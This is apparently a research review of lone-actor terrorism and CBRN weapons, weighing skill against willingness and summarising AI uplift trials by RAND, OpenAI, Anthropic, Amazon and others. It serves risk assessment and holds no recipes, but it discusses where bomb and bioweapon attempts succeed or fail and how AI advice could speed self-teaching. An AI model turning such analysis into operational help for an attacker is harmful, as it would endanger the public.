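*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned an attack alone or, in some cases, in an isolated pair. All had been convicted or had died during the attack. Three people coded each case separately, mostly from news reports, and then reconciled their answers. Welner reports in a review of the paper that about 53% were socially isolated, 37% lived alone, one in five had received hands-on training, 46% had learned from online sources, and half had bomb-making manuals at home. Welner also reports that in 58% of cases somebody else knew specific details of the research, planning or preparation.

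*Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) covers the 43 of these cases with the most information, plus 12 others. The 55 attackers and plotters were active in Europe and North America between the late 1970s and 2015. One researcher coded 198 variables for each person as yes, no, unknown or not applicable.

In *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America*, Hamm and Spaaij (2015) found 98 US cases between 1940 and 2013. Three raters coded 21 variables. Hamm and Spaaij then excluded 15 police stings because an informant or undercover agent had taken part, which left 83 cases.

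*Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) covers 30 European countries from 2000 to 2014. Its data include cells of two or three people, and list 120 perpetrators in 98 plots, 72 of which became attacks. A longer paper on the same database, *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (2016), describes how the team built it. They started from the Global Terrorism Database, searched the news in local languages and consulted experts on each country. Different teams coded some of the same cases as a check.

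These collections share many cases and rely mainly on public reports, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. They also define a lone actor in different ways. Schuurman and colleagues, for example, excluded pairs, reasoning that two people already influence each other as a group does.

Lone actors seem to do less preparation than groups. Smith and colleagues (2015), cited by Schuurman and colleagues, counted preparatory acts before 476 terrorist incidents in the United States and found three times as many for groups and cells as for lone actors. But lone actors can still take a long time to prepare. In Schuurman's cases, most parts of the preparation began months or years before the attack or arrest, though these were the best-documented cases, and a long plot leaves more to document. Many of the plotters also seem to have wanted to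 do something violent, and begun collecting weapons, before they thought much about what they would do. A long delay is therefore poor evidence that the attack was difficult.

### Why attackers choose simple weapons

Clarke and Newman use the acronym MURDEROUS to describe an attractive weapon: multipurpose, undetectable, removable (portable), destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for the user. A kitchen knife meets most of these criteria but is not very destructive. A home-made bomb may be more destructive, but it is complicated, unreliable and dangerous to its maker.

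Nobody has validated the criteria empirically. They also have no weights, so an analyst can use them to explain almost any choice after the event, saying that an attacker chose a bomb because it was destructive or a knife because it was obtainable. The claim about obtainability is at least testable, because access to guns varies between countries. Ellis and colleagues found that lone actors were more likely to use guns where more people legally owned them. All five attacks in Germany involved guns, whereas guns caused none of the deaths or injuries in Britain.

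The same database shows how differently plots turn out depending on the weapon. Another 21% of the plots involved various types of weapon.

| Weapon | Share of plots | Share of these plots that became attacks | Deaths per attack | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 31% | 100% | 6.65 | 89% |
| Explosives | 17% | 45% | 0.57 | 4% |
| Blades | 12% | 92% | 0.36 | 2% |

The 100% figure for firearms is probably too high. A gun owner who is planning a shooting may do little that looks suspicious until the day of the attack, so the police may only learn of the plot when he carries it out. If they arrest him earlier for something else, the plot may never be recorded as terrorism.

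Vehicle and knife attacks became much more prominent in the West during the 2010s. In Ellis's data, which end in 2014, only about a dozen plots in fifteen years relied on blades alone. Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder, who reviewed 109 sources on lone-actor terrorism, report that a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice in July 2016, killing 86 people, and that a lorry attack in Berlin that December killed 12. In 2017 attackers drove into people in London, Stockholm and New York.

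People already had lorries and knives and knew how to use them. The change was that the Islamic State group was calling on supporters in the West to act alone, through magazines, speeches, videos and social media (Pantucci, Ellis and Chaplais 2015, a literature review also called *Lone-Actor Terrorism*). Each attack that made the news then gave others an example to follow. The idea of using a vehicle is know-how, like the method in the Kia videos, but it can be passed on in one sentence. Pantucci and colleagues also cite researchers who see lone attacks as an adaptation to the pressure that intelligence agencies had put on organised plots. If they are right, some of the rise in lone attacks was displacement from more complex ones, and the number of willing people may have grown less than readers would have assumed from the headlines.

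### From rarity to willingness

The argument that willingness limits simple attacks has two premises. The first is that almost everyone has the means to carry one out. Nearly every home has a kitchen knife, and most adults in the West can drive.

Attacks by lone actors are also very rare. Ellis and colleagues found 72 in fifteen years in countries with about half a billion inhabitants, or roughly one a year for every 100 million people. Hamm and Spaaij's 45 American attacks between 2001 and 2013 give a similar rate. These totals include bombings, so simple attacks were rarer still. Even if the researchers had missed nine attacks out of ten, there would have been only about ten a year per 100 million people.

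The argument that capability is not the limit rests mostly on the first premise. If 80% of willing people are already able to attack, as in the earlier example, better instruction can add at most a quarter to the number of attacks, however common attacks are. When almost everyone is able, attacks are very rare either because very few people are willing or because somebody stops nearly all of those who are. People who make this argument usually leave out the second possibility.

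In the European data, 26 of the 98 known plots never became attacks. If all 26 had gone ahead, there would have been 36% more attacks, but still very few. Nearly all the plots involving blades went ahead. So unless families and the police stop many people before anyone records a plot, simple attacks are rare because few people are willing to carry them out.

Events also prompt attacks, as one would expect if motivation were the constraint. Hamm and Spaaij saw signs of copying in a third of their cases, though they had not been looking for it. Ellis and colleagues found indications that 47% of right-wing perpetrators in Britain acted partly in response to the 2013 murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in London. That murder could have motivated them, but it didn't give them new skills. Evidence of this kind is easy to overstate, because a search of the months before an attack will usually turn up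 something that could have set the attacker off.

### What other people knew beforehand

The number of lone attackers who could have been stopped depends partly on how many revealed beforehand, deliberately or not, that they wanted to commit violence or were able to. Researchers call this leakage. Published estimates of the share of lone actors who leaked range from about a tenth to more than four fifths, largely because researchers count different things.

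| What counted as leakage | Share of lone actors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Telling others about extremist convictions | 86% | Schuurman and colleagues |
| Announcing an attack or implying that one was coming | 84% before September 2001, 76% after | Hamm and Spaaij |
| Giving others the idea that something suspicious and possibly violent was going on | 58% | Schuurman and colleagues |
| Any sign of extreme views or of an intention to act | 46% | Ellis and colleagues |
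| Expressing a wish to commit some unspecified attack | about 33% | Schuurman and colleagues |
| Revealing specific intentions, such as whom they meant to kill | 26% | Schuurman and colleagues |
| Sharing details of the planned attack | about 10% | Ellis and colleagues |

Ellis and colleagues report that 21% shared details. This seems to be 21% of the people who leaked anything, or about a tenth of all perpetrators.

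At least one gap in the table probably reflects how much information the researchers had rather than how they defined leakage. Ellis and colleagues used a broad definition but found leakage in only 46% of cases, whereas 86% of Schuurman's sample had told somebody about their convictions. A remark to a flatmate counts only if a journalist or a court wrote it down. Schuurman and colleagues chose cases with plenty of information, while Ellis and colleagues had many entries marked "unknown".

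A warning can also come too late to prevent an attack. Hamm and Spaaij's category includes warnings that came only hours beforehand. On the morning of a shooting at Los Angeles airport in 2013, the gunman sent his brother a text that sounded suicidal. Their father called the local police, who called police in Los Angeles, and officers reached the gunman's flat about 45 minutes after the shooting had begun. Gill (2024), in *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet*, reports that 32% of leaks came within a week of the attack and that 38% led to no further action.

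One reason people don't act on such remarks is that, as Schuurman and colleagues point out, many more people make threats than carry them out. Even a formal report may not prevent an attack. The teenager who killed three girls with a knife in Southport, England, in 2024 had been referred three times to government prevention programmes, according to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, a review of research on such offenders.

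Many lone actors therefore had potential handlers, in Felson's sense of people close enough to restrain them. But the collections mostly contain people whom no handler restrained. If a mother talks her son out of an attack and tells nobody, the case won't appear in any database. We therefore can't use leakage rates among known attackers and plotters to estimate how often a friend or relative prevents an attack.

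### Are planning and nerve capabilities?

Owning a knife doesn't make someone able to kill with it. Pantucci and colleagues summarise three explanations by Ramón Spaaij for why lone attacks have not increased more: few people radicalise to the point of violence, it is hard to turn theory into action, and a lone attacker has nobody to help him through the fear. Only the first is purely a matter of motivation. Schuurman and colleagues likewise treat overcoming the moral barrier to killing as part of acquiring capability. *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?*, a study of British cases that drew on non-public records, reports that the vast majority of lone actors showed signs of gaining capability "both psychologically and technically".

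The evidence on planning supports the original argument fairly well. About 71% of Schuurman's sample did at least rudimentary planning, but only 26% took steps to keep the plot secret and only about a third practised shooting. Most left incriminating material lying around at home. Even so, 74% carried out an attack, though some of those attacks failed. Poor planners get caught more often, but poor planning evidently doesn't stop most people from attempting a simple attack.

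Nerve is harder to classify as motivation or ability. If motivation means willingness to go through with an attack, a person who holds the knife but can't use it is not fully motivated, though he could also reasonably be said to lack ability. For estimates of uplift, the label matters less than what kind of help would change his mind. Instructions won't give him nerve, but praise from people he admires might, and so might an AI system that agrees with him every night. Such encouragement could increase the number of simple attacks even though everybody already has the technical means.

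Willingness also depends partly on ability. Schuurman and colleagues argue that people rarely stay motivated unless they believe they can succeed, and suggest that lone actors may fit their intentions to what they can do. A knife attack already looks feasible to almost anyone, so better instructions would do little to make it more tempting. But some people who find a knife attack pointless or repugnant may be willing to do something more ambitious if it seemed within reach. Their unwillingness to carry out a simple attack therefore doesn't mean they are unwilling to attack at all.

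### Plots that left no record

Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that many plots never become public, especially if the plotter gave up or the authorities stepped in early. The other collections are even more selective because Gill and colleagues required a conviction or a death, and Schuurman and colleagues wanted cases with rich information. None of these collections would include a man who bought a knife, spent a week thinking about attacking someone and then decided against it.

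People who considered a simple attack but never carried it out are missing from the count, and they probably didn't lack skill. A knife attack, for example, poses no technical problem. Most likely they lost the will, or somebody talked them out of it. If we could count them, the case that lack of capability isn't what limits simple attacks would be stronger.

Unrecorded plots weaken the case against opportunity. The calculation above, in which prevention stopped 26 of 98 plots, covers only recorded plots. If, for each of those, ten more ended early because a relative hid the car keys or the police arrested the plotter for an unrelated assault, then other people would be holding down the number of attacks far more than the European data suggest. Researchers can say with some confidence that a lack of skill is not what makes simple attacks rare, but they are much less sure how much of the rarity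 is due to unwillingness and how much to people who intervene.

Some of the missing plotters tried to build a bomb, failed and gave up. Their failure is evidence that capability limits complex attacks, and their decision to give up shows that someone willing to bomb a building isn't always willing to stab a stranger.

### How many attacks, and how many deaths

The argument so far concerns the number of attacks. The number of deaths also depends on how many people each attack kills:

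deaths = number of attacks × deaths per attack

Most lone actors kill nobody. In the European data, 76% of plots caused no deaths and 58% caused no injuries either. Only about a third of the plots that became attacks killed anyone. Some attackers may not have been trying to kill, since the database includes arson, but many tried and failed.

Lack of skill seems to be part of what limits these attacks. Perpetrators with military training or experience killed an average of 2.29 people, against 1.47 for the rest. The average for the rest falls to 0.68 without Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 and had no military training. The authorities or others prevented 18% of the attacks planned by people with a military background and 36% of the rest. These differences could have other causes, such as easier access to guns, and Ellis and colleagues do not treat them as proof that training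 made the attackers more dangerous.

Written instructions seem to have helped much less than training. Twenty-one of the European perpetrators downloaded manuals, mostly on explosives. Ten of them set off or planted bombs, but only Breivik's bomb killed anyone, and its eight victims were nearly all the deaths from explosives in the database. Ellis and colleagues wonder whether the manuals were accurate. Michael Kenney, whom Pantucci and colleagues cite, offers another explanation, which is that a manual can convey abstract technical knowledge but not the practical skill that comes from repetition. A more accurate source of advice would help a good deal if the manuals were the problem, but less if the perpetrators lacked practice.

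Access to weapons may matter even more than skill. Britain had 38 plots, in which two people died. France had 11, and four shootings there killed 19 people. Differences in skill or determination are unlikely to explain this gap, but guns were much easier to get in France. The numbers are small enough that one or two attacks could change the comparison, but they suggest that opportunity has a large effect on how deadly simple attacks are.

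Lone attackers in the United States shifted from bombs to guns. In Hamm and Spaaij's data, their bombs killed or injured 234 people before September 2001 and only six afterwards. Hamm and Spaaij suggest that this may reflect the strict controls on bomb-making materials introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. They also note that gun laws had become looser. Deaths per attack rose from about 0.6 to about 1.2 between the two periods. Part of that rise may be due to a few serial attackers who lowered the earlier average, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who carried out 16 bombings. Even so, controlling one kind of weapon helps less when a deadlier one is easy to buy.

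Deaths per attack vary enormously around these averages. Breivik alone caused about two fifths of the roughly 195 deaths in the European database. A small change in how many attackers reach that level would affect the death toll more than a large change in how many attack with knives. At the European averages, one shooting kills as many people as about 18 knife attacks. A very deadly attack does not always take skill, since the driver in Nice killed more people than Breivik did.

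So a lack of skill could explain part of why most simple attacks kill so few people, even if it does little to explain why such attacks are rare. Technical help would make the most difference to someone who is already willing to kill, has no gun and wants to do more harm than he could with what he has at home. If he decides to build a weapon, he is no longer planning a simple attack. In the European data, more than half of the plots with explosives never got as far as an attack.

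## What has kept individuals and small groups from mass-casualty weapons?

A lack of skill should matter most for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Terrorists rarely use them. *Breaking taboos*, a study of why insurgents pursue such weapons, counts 433 cases among 181,691 terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2017, or about one in 420. The usual explanation is that these weapons are too hard to make, but perhaps few people have tried, because guns, vehicles and ordinary bombs already do what most attackers want.

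### What the counts of attempts show

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps a public record of attempts called the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, gives these counts of attempts by terrorists to obtain a weapon:

| Attempts to obtain a weapon | Number | Successful | Share |
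|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| Biological agents only | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Individuals only | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Individuals seeking biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |

Righetti warns that such databases probably overrepresent successes, which are easier to observe than plots that came to nothing. A success rate of one in five may therefore make skill look like a smaller obstacle than it is for an individual who wants a biological weapon. Nobody knows how many failed attempts the compilers missed, but if they missed one failure for every attempt by an individual that they recorded, the true success rate for individuals would be 13% instead of 26%.

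It's also unclear what counts as a success in Righetti's figures. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder 2025), START's own report on a slightly larger version of the database, uses "success" for the share of events that became attacks or attempted attacks. By that count there were 28 biological attacks, close to Righetti's 26 successes, so Righetti's figures probably measure attacks too. If so, a plotter arrested with a working poison counts as a failure, while an attack with a useless substance is a success.

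Very few of these weapons could have killed large numbers of people. About half of the biological events involved toxins such as ricin. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, and they don't spread from person to person. Binder found no attack or attempted attack since 2011 that used a biological agent other than a toxin. The 284 attacks of all types killed at least 546 people over 35 years, about two per attack. Only 65 of the attacks are known to have killed anyone through the agent itself.

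An older survey by the weapons historian W. Seth Carus supports the same conclusion as the database and has the same weakness, since a historian would seldom have learned of interest that came to nothing. Carus found 14 twentieth-century cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons, eight of whom (57%) acquired them. Righetti, who cites the survey, thinks this rate is also too high.

The evidence on whether lone actors do worse than organisations is mixed. In Righetti's counts, individuals succeed less often than attackers in general. But START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* covers 458 events up to 2011, and in that data 51% of plots by lone actors and small cells became attacks, compared with 42% of plots by formal organisations. The two comparisons cover different years, and only the second groups small cells with individuals, so neither ranking is secure.

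The quality of the plots differs more clearly. Ackerman and Pinson's *An Army of One* (2014) found that plots by lone actors and small cells had been cruder, smaller and less frequent than those by organisations, and that these people largely fitted their ambitions to their capabilities. That would help to explain why they reached the attack stage so often, since easier plots are more likely to be carried out.

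### Four well-known cases

The counts can't show why any particular plot failed or stayed small. Four cases that analysts often cite give more detail.

In 1984, leading members of a religious commune in Oregon, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, contaminated salad bars in a nearby town with salmonella. They hoped to keep opponents away from the polls in a county election. The attack made 751 people ill and killed nobody. A nurse led the work, and the commune's own medical laboratory gave them an ordinary reason to buy bacteria. They apparently meant the attack as a trial for election day, but then dropped the plan. Lack of capability doesn't seem to have limited the harm, since they wanted to make people ill temporarily and chose an agent that would do that.

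Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls the Japanese cult's biological weapons programme the most extensive by any non-state group to date. The cult recruited scientists, and Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. Its attempts with anthrax and other biological agents all failed, but Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that these failures did not dissuade it. The cult turned to chemical weapons instead, and in March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people.

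Aum's history is good evidence that money and determination are not enough to produce a working biological weapon. The cult had both, and the police left it largely alone until 1995, yet its biological work killed no one. Its switch to sarin, which did kill people, is also the kind of displacement that worries critics of situational prevention, because the substitute was more harmful than the original method.

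Someone with much less money sent the anthrax letters to American journalists and senators in the autumn of 2001. The letters killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the sender had sophisticated laboratory equipment and the knowledge to use it, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher in the US government's biodefence programme, was solely responsible. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence, and his motive remains uncertain.

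Capability, opportunity or both could explain the difference between Aum and the anthrax letters. Aum, a rich cult without the right experience, failed for years, whereas one expert, Ivins, apparently succeeded alone. Ivins had the capability, from decades of practice, but his job also gave him the opportunity, through access to a secure laboratory and to the bacterium itself. An equally skilled person without the laboratory might have failed too.

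The last case, that of Anders Breivik, involved no CBRN weapon. Breivik had dropped out of high school and paid for his attack from his savings and then with credit cards. He collected bomb-making manuals online, by his own account more than 600, though he tended to exaggerate. Ravndal, who attended the trial for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that none of the recipes would work with the fertiliser on sale. After the Oklahoma City bombing, European governments had required manufacturers to weaken it. Breivik experimented until he had a working bomb, but made only one of the three he had planned. It killed eight people in Oslo. He then killed 69 people in a gun attack on the island of Utøya, a target he chose when he realised he would have no second bomb.

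| Case | Who | Capability | Motivation | Opportunity | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | Inner circle of a large commune | Medical training | To make voters ill | Own medical laboratory | None |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990s | Large cult | Scientists and money, but repeated failure in biology | Strong and lasting | Own premises, little police attention | 13 in the subway attack |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Probably one insider | Expert | Uncertain | Secure laboratory and the agent itself | 5 |
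| Breivik, 2011 | Lone actor | Self-taught | Strong and lasting | Guns available, fertiliser weakened | 8 by bomb, 69 by gun |

Only the last two are lone-actor cases, and the first of those counts only if the FBI is right. Aum was far too large to be a small cell. The Rajneeshee plotters were few, but they had a commune of thousands behind them. It is plausible, as people often argue, that if Aum couldn't do it with $60 million, one person at home certainly can't. But a group also has problems that a lone actor doesn't, such as leaders who demand results and colleagues who hide mistakes.

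The four cases also leave out the person AI is most likely to help, someone without training who works alone on a chemical or biological weapon. Ivins would have had little need for a chatbot's help, and Breivik chose a bomb and guns. Such a person may be missing from the list of famous attacks because nobody of that kind has seriously tried, so the absence doesn't prove that the task is too hard.

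### Can words carry the skill?

The dispute over the task's difficulty centres on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn only by practice, such as riding a bicycle. If weapons work depends on such skill, improved written advice, which is mostly what AI supplies, will help little.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, has long argued that tacit knowledge is a lasting barrier. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* applies this argument to AI. Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. The scientists who designed it sent samples and extensive instructions to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not produce it until the designers came and worked beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took another three years, bringing the total to five. She concludes that instructions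 leave out knowledge their writers don't realise they have, and that they always need adjusting to local conditions, which itself takes experience.

She thinks AI doesn't solve the problem because a novice can't tell good advice from bad. She also thinks some of the necessary knowledge is spread across teams and institutions, so no one person can have all of it.

Brent and McKelvey reject this in a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that what people call tacit knowledge consists of separate abilities, many of which somebody could put into words. Their leading example is Breivik, who had no scientific training but learned difficult chemistry from the internet and solved problems as they came up. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), which summarizes the paper, they consider his work easily more complex than virologists'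 laboratory techniques. They then questioned three AI models from 2024 about recreating a known virus and judged the guidance accurate.

Neither side's main example fits a lone attacker very well. The Soviet factory was trying to make a weapon for a superpower's arsenal, in quantity and to a military standard. An attacker could be satisfied with much less. Righetti notes that many of the claims about tacit knowledge rest on cases from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have become simpler since. The factory staff also learned eventually, so the episode shows that the skill was slow to pass on, but not that it can't be passed on without a teacher.

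If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters alone, they are evidence against the idea that no individual can hold all the necessary knowledge. A defender of that idea could reply that Ivins had absorbed his institution's knowledge over a career and was still using its equipment, and that an outsider lacks both. The defender could then still argue that novices lack the necessary knowledge, but would have to give up the stronger claim that no individual can hold it.

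Breivik's bomb is weak support for Brent and McKelvey's side, partly because making it took chemistry rather than biology. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of Aum, said biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas properly trained people can make chemical weapons by following a recipe. This fits Aum's own record of failing with biological weapons and succeeding with chemical ones. Brent and McKelvey's argument depends on Breivik's chemistry being comparable to virology, and measuring how complicated the steps are doesn't establish that, because a procedure with few steps can still require practised skill.

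Of the 21 European lone actors who downloaded manuals, only Breivik killed anyone with a bomb. A theory based on his case also has to explain why the other twenty did not.

His success shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire the skill without a teacher. He still needed practice, because the published recipes failed him and he got past that by trial and error. This should still worry anyone who relies on tacit knowledge as a safeguard, because an adviser that answers questions at every failed attempt could make such self-teaching faster.

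Aum's failure with anthrax can be read either way. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, attributes it to the same intangible obstacles that held back state programmes. But according to OODA Loop's *Technical Hurdles Separate Terrorists From Biowarfare*, the strain the cult had obtained was harmless, and its scientists didn't know it. If that was the main reason, the cult lacked a fact that could be put into words, rather than a skill. Other things also went wrong, so it's hard to say how much a better-informed cult would have achieved.

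Specialists still disagree widely about how much skill it takes to recreate a virus. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to do it outside their own specialism, while others thought that most novices could manage with online resources. In an earlier exercise, twelve experts put the chance of success at 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled people. In a larger forecasting survey, the median estimate for someone with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering was 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year.

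These are opinions, and the answers varied enormously. Still, they suggest a way to combine the two positions: acquiring tacit knowledge takes time, and some people will spend that time. If so, the need for tacit knowledge protects well against an attacker who loses interest after a few weeks but poorly against one like Breivik. Controlled trials can measure whether AI shortens that time for novices working at a laboratory bench. Accurate answers in a conversation with two experts don't show whether it does, because experts know what to ask.

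Guardians can slow the learning further. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy hurts a weapons programme because it restricts who can talk to whom. In her article on AI, she adds that the prospect of an inspection or a police visit has led programmes, including Aum's, to stop work, move equipment or destroy material. A lone actor has no colleagues to keep apart, but he can't ask an expert for help without raising suspicion. A private conversation with an AI system removes some of that difficulty.

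### Perhaps few people wanted them

The explanations above assume that people have been trying and failing. The rival explanation is that hardly anyone has tried, because other weapons serve most attackers better. Bergen (2026), in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center, compares Ivins, one of America's leading experts on biological weapons, with Omar Mateen, who shot 49 people dead at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016. Mateen had no training from any terrorist group, yet he killed about ten times as many people as Ivins apparently did.

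Someone who only wants to kill has little reason to prefer a weapon that is harder to make and less deadly in practice. The attacks in START's database killed an average of about two people each, while the shootings by lone actors in the European data killed an average of between six and seven, although Breivik's raised that figure a good deal. Insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to their bombs in 2006 and 2007, but a CIA officer who worked against them told Bergen that the victims died from the blast rather than the chlorine.

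Breivik seems to have reasoned this way. His manifesto discusses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at length, and he was plainly not repelled by them. But he wrote that they might be an option "if we feel that conventional approaches are fruitless", as Blair, Gregg and Garbose report in the Federation of American Scientists' *Norway’s Anders Brevik* (2011). Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained anthrax. Breivik was persistent and self-taught, and he had money and an interest in these weapons, but he spent his effort on conventional ones.

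The trend over time is also hard to explain by a lack of skill alone. Since about 2000, online information has multiplied and laboratory work has become easier. If a lack of know-how had been holding back many willing people, attempts should have increased. Binder finds that they have generally fallen, with a few surges, and that 2017 was the last year with more than ten events. Better policing and tighter control of materials may account for part of the fall, and some recent plots may not be public yet. But the decline is what one would expect if few people wanted such weapons.

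Binder's figures on ordinary criminals support the same conclusion. Twelve individuals killed five or more people each, 203 in all, in poisonings or similar attacks. All had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. So people without much training can kill on that scale with a chemical or a toxin. If ideological lone actors had badly wanted to do the same, a few of them should have succeeded.

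All of this applies less strongly to the most destructive weapons. Nobody has shown that an untrained individual could cause an epidemic, and an epidemic has no easy substitute. A rifle is enough for an attacker who wants to kill fifty people but not for one who wants to kill a million, who may be held back only by a lack of skill. Attackers with that aim must be very rare, but they have included Aum's leaders.

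*Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a suggestion by Holden Karnofsky, who writes on risks from AI, that the people who know how to make a biological weapon hardly overlap with those who want to use one. AI would matter because it could give the people who want to use such a weapon the skills to make it. Willingness and ability would then be correlated, so multiplying their separate probabilities could give a wrong estimate of how many people have both. The small overlap would also explain why trained biologists so rarely misuse their skills, without implying that everyone else is equally peaceful.

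The record fits Karnofsky's suggestion only roughly. Binder reports that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, as Karnofsky would expect. But extremists are not an uneducated group. Bergen cites a study of 335 terrorists by Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog, in which engineering was by far the most popular subject among those who had been to university. Engineers don't usually know how to grow a virus, but they may learn faster than most people. In START's data on individual plotters, about 70% of those whose education is known had studied at university. But education is known for barely a quarter of the plotters, and journalists are more likely to mention a degree than the lack of one.

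Plotters who changed their minds are perhaps the best evidence of what attackers want. Binder knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned, at least 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. One British couple planned a ricin attack in 2016 and then turned to a bomb. An Islamic State cell in Sydney went from a chemical plot to a bomb on an aircraft and, when that failed, back to chemicals. These people treated the weapon as a means and chose whatever seemed most likely to work. Binder suspects that other people behind successful conventional attacks also looked into CBRN weapons first but left no trace of it.

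Such switching makes the two explanations hard to distinguish. The couple gave up on ricin, which suggests low demand, but they may have given up because it was difficult. Ackerman and Pinson found that lone actors fit their ambitions to their capabilities, so many attackers may show no interest in these weapons because they have correctly judged them too difficult to obtain. A count of attempts made while the weapons were hard to obtain therefore doesn't show how many people would want them if they became easy to obtain.

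## How much does AI help novices in controlled trials?

Experiments can separate lack of skill from lack of interest more easily than records of real plots can. Researchers recruit people who have no wish to hurt anyone, give them tasks that resemble part of a plot, and let only some of them use AI.

### How an uplift trial works

In a typical uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Everyone attempts the same task, and judges who don't know who had AI score the results by a rule set in advance. Since chance decided who got AI, a difference between the groups too large to be luck is probably due to AI.

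The word "uplift" implies a comparison with other available means, which the internet-only group provides. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), AI safety researchers use the word mainly for gains that might create risk, while researchers who study human performance use it for any measurable improvement.

### Written plans

The earliest trials asked people to write plans and found little effect. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND report, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with AI models from the summer of 2023. The models made no significant difference to how viable the plans were. Walsh (2024) points out that no team, with or without AI, produced a plan that the judges thought likely to succeed.

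OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but as Walsh notes, the same gains could have been significant with more participants. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so we can't tell whether they gained more because of their training or because of the model.

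Anthropic's 2025 trial, in which novices wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, gave a much larger figure. Plans scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with the internet alone, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But earlier trials of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). And a plan that scores 2.5 times as high isn't 2.5 times as likely to work, because one missing step can ruin a plan that earns most of the marks.

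The largest planning trial, which Gupta and colleagues ran for Amazon, had 527 participants and tested an unnamed model that the company had not yet released. Most participants had taken a relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Some planned an attack from scratch with AI. Others planned without it on the first day and used it to improve their plans on the second. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, came to at least a tenth of the scoring scale and appeared in both comparisons. Only plans for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, showed uplift that met this standard. Plans for biological weapons showed the least uplift.

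This rule could miss real help, since a model that is useful to beginners may add little to a finished plan. But nobody in the trial revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra day rather than the model. Amazon retrained the model and changed its filters, and the model no longer met the standard in a repeat test.

The AI company Reflection tested a much newer model, Beam, for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). A small number of novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. Plans written with Beam scored lower, but the trial was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The result is therefore weak evidence that releasing Beam would add little to what Kimi K3 already offers. Because the trial had no internet-only group, it provides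 no evidence about how much either model adds to a search engine.

### Problems at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to about 17%, so novices with AI still got about five in six answers wrong. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer were about four times as high with AI (17 to 83, compared with 5 to 95), while accuracy was about three and a half times as high. The size of the effect is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 2.63 to 6.87.

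Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four collections that experts had also tried. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this comparison overstates the novices' relative ability. More surprisingly, AI often did better alone than when novices used it. On one molecular biology test, AI scored 0.49 by itself and novices using it scored 0.25. Many of the novices evidently didn't know when to trust it or what to ask.

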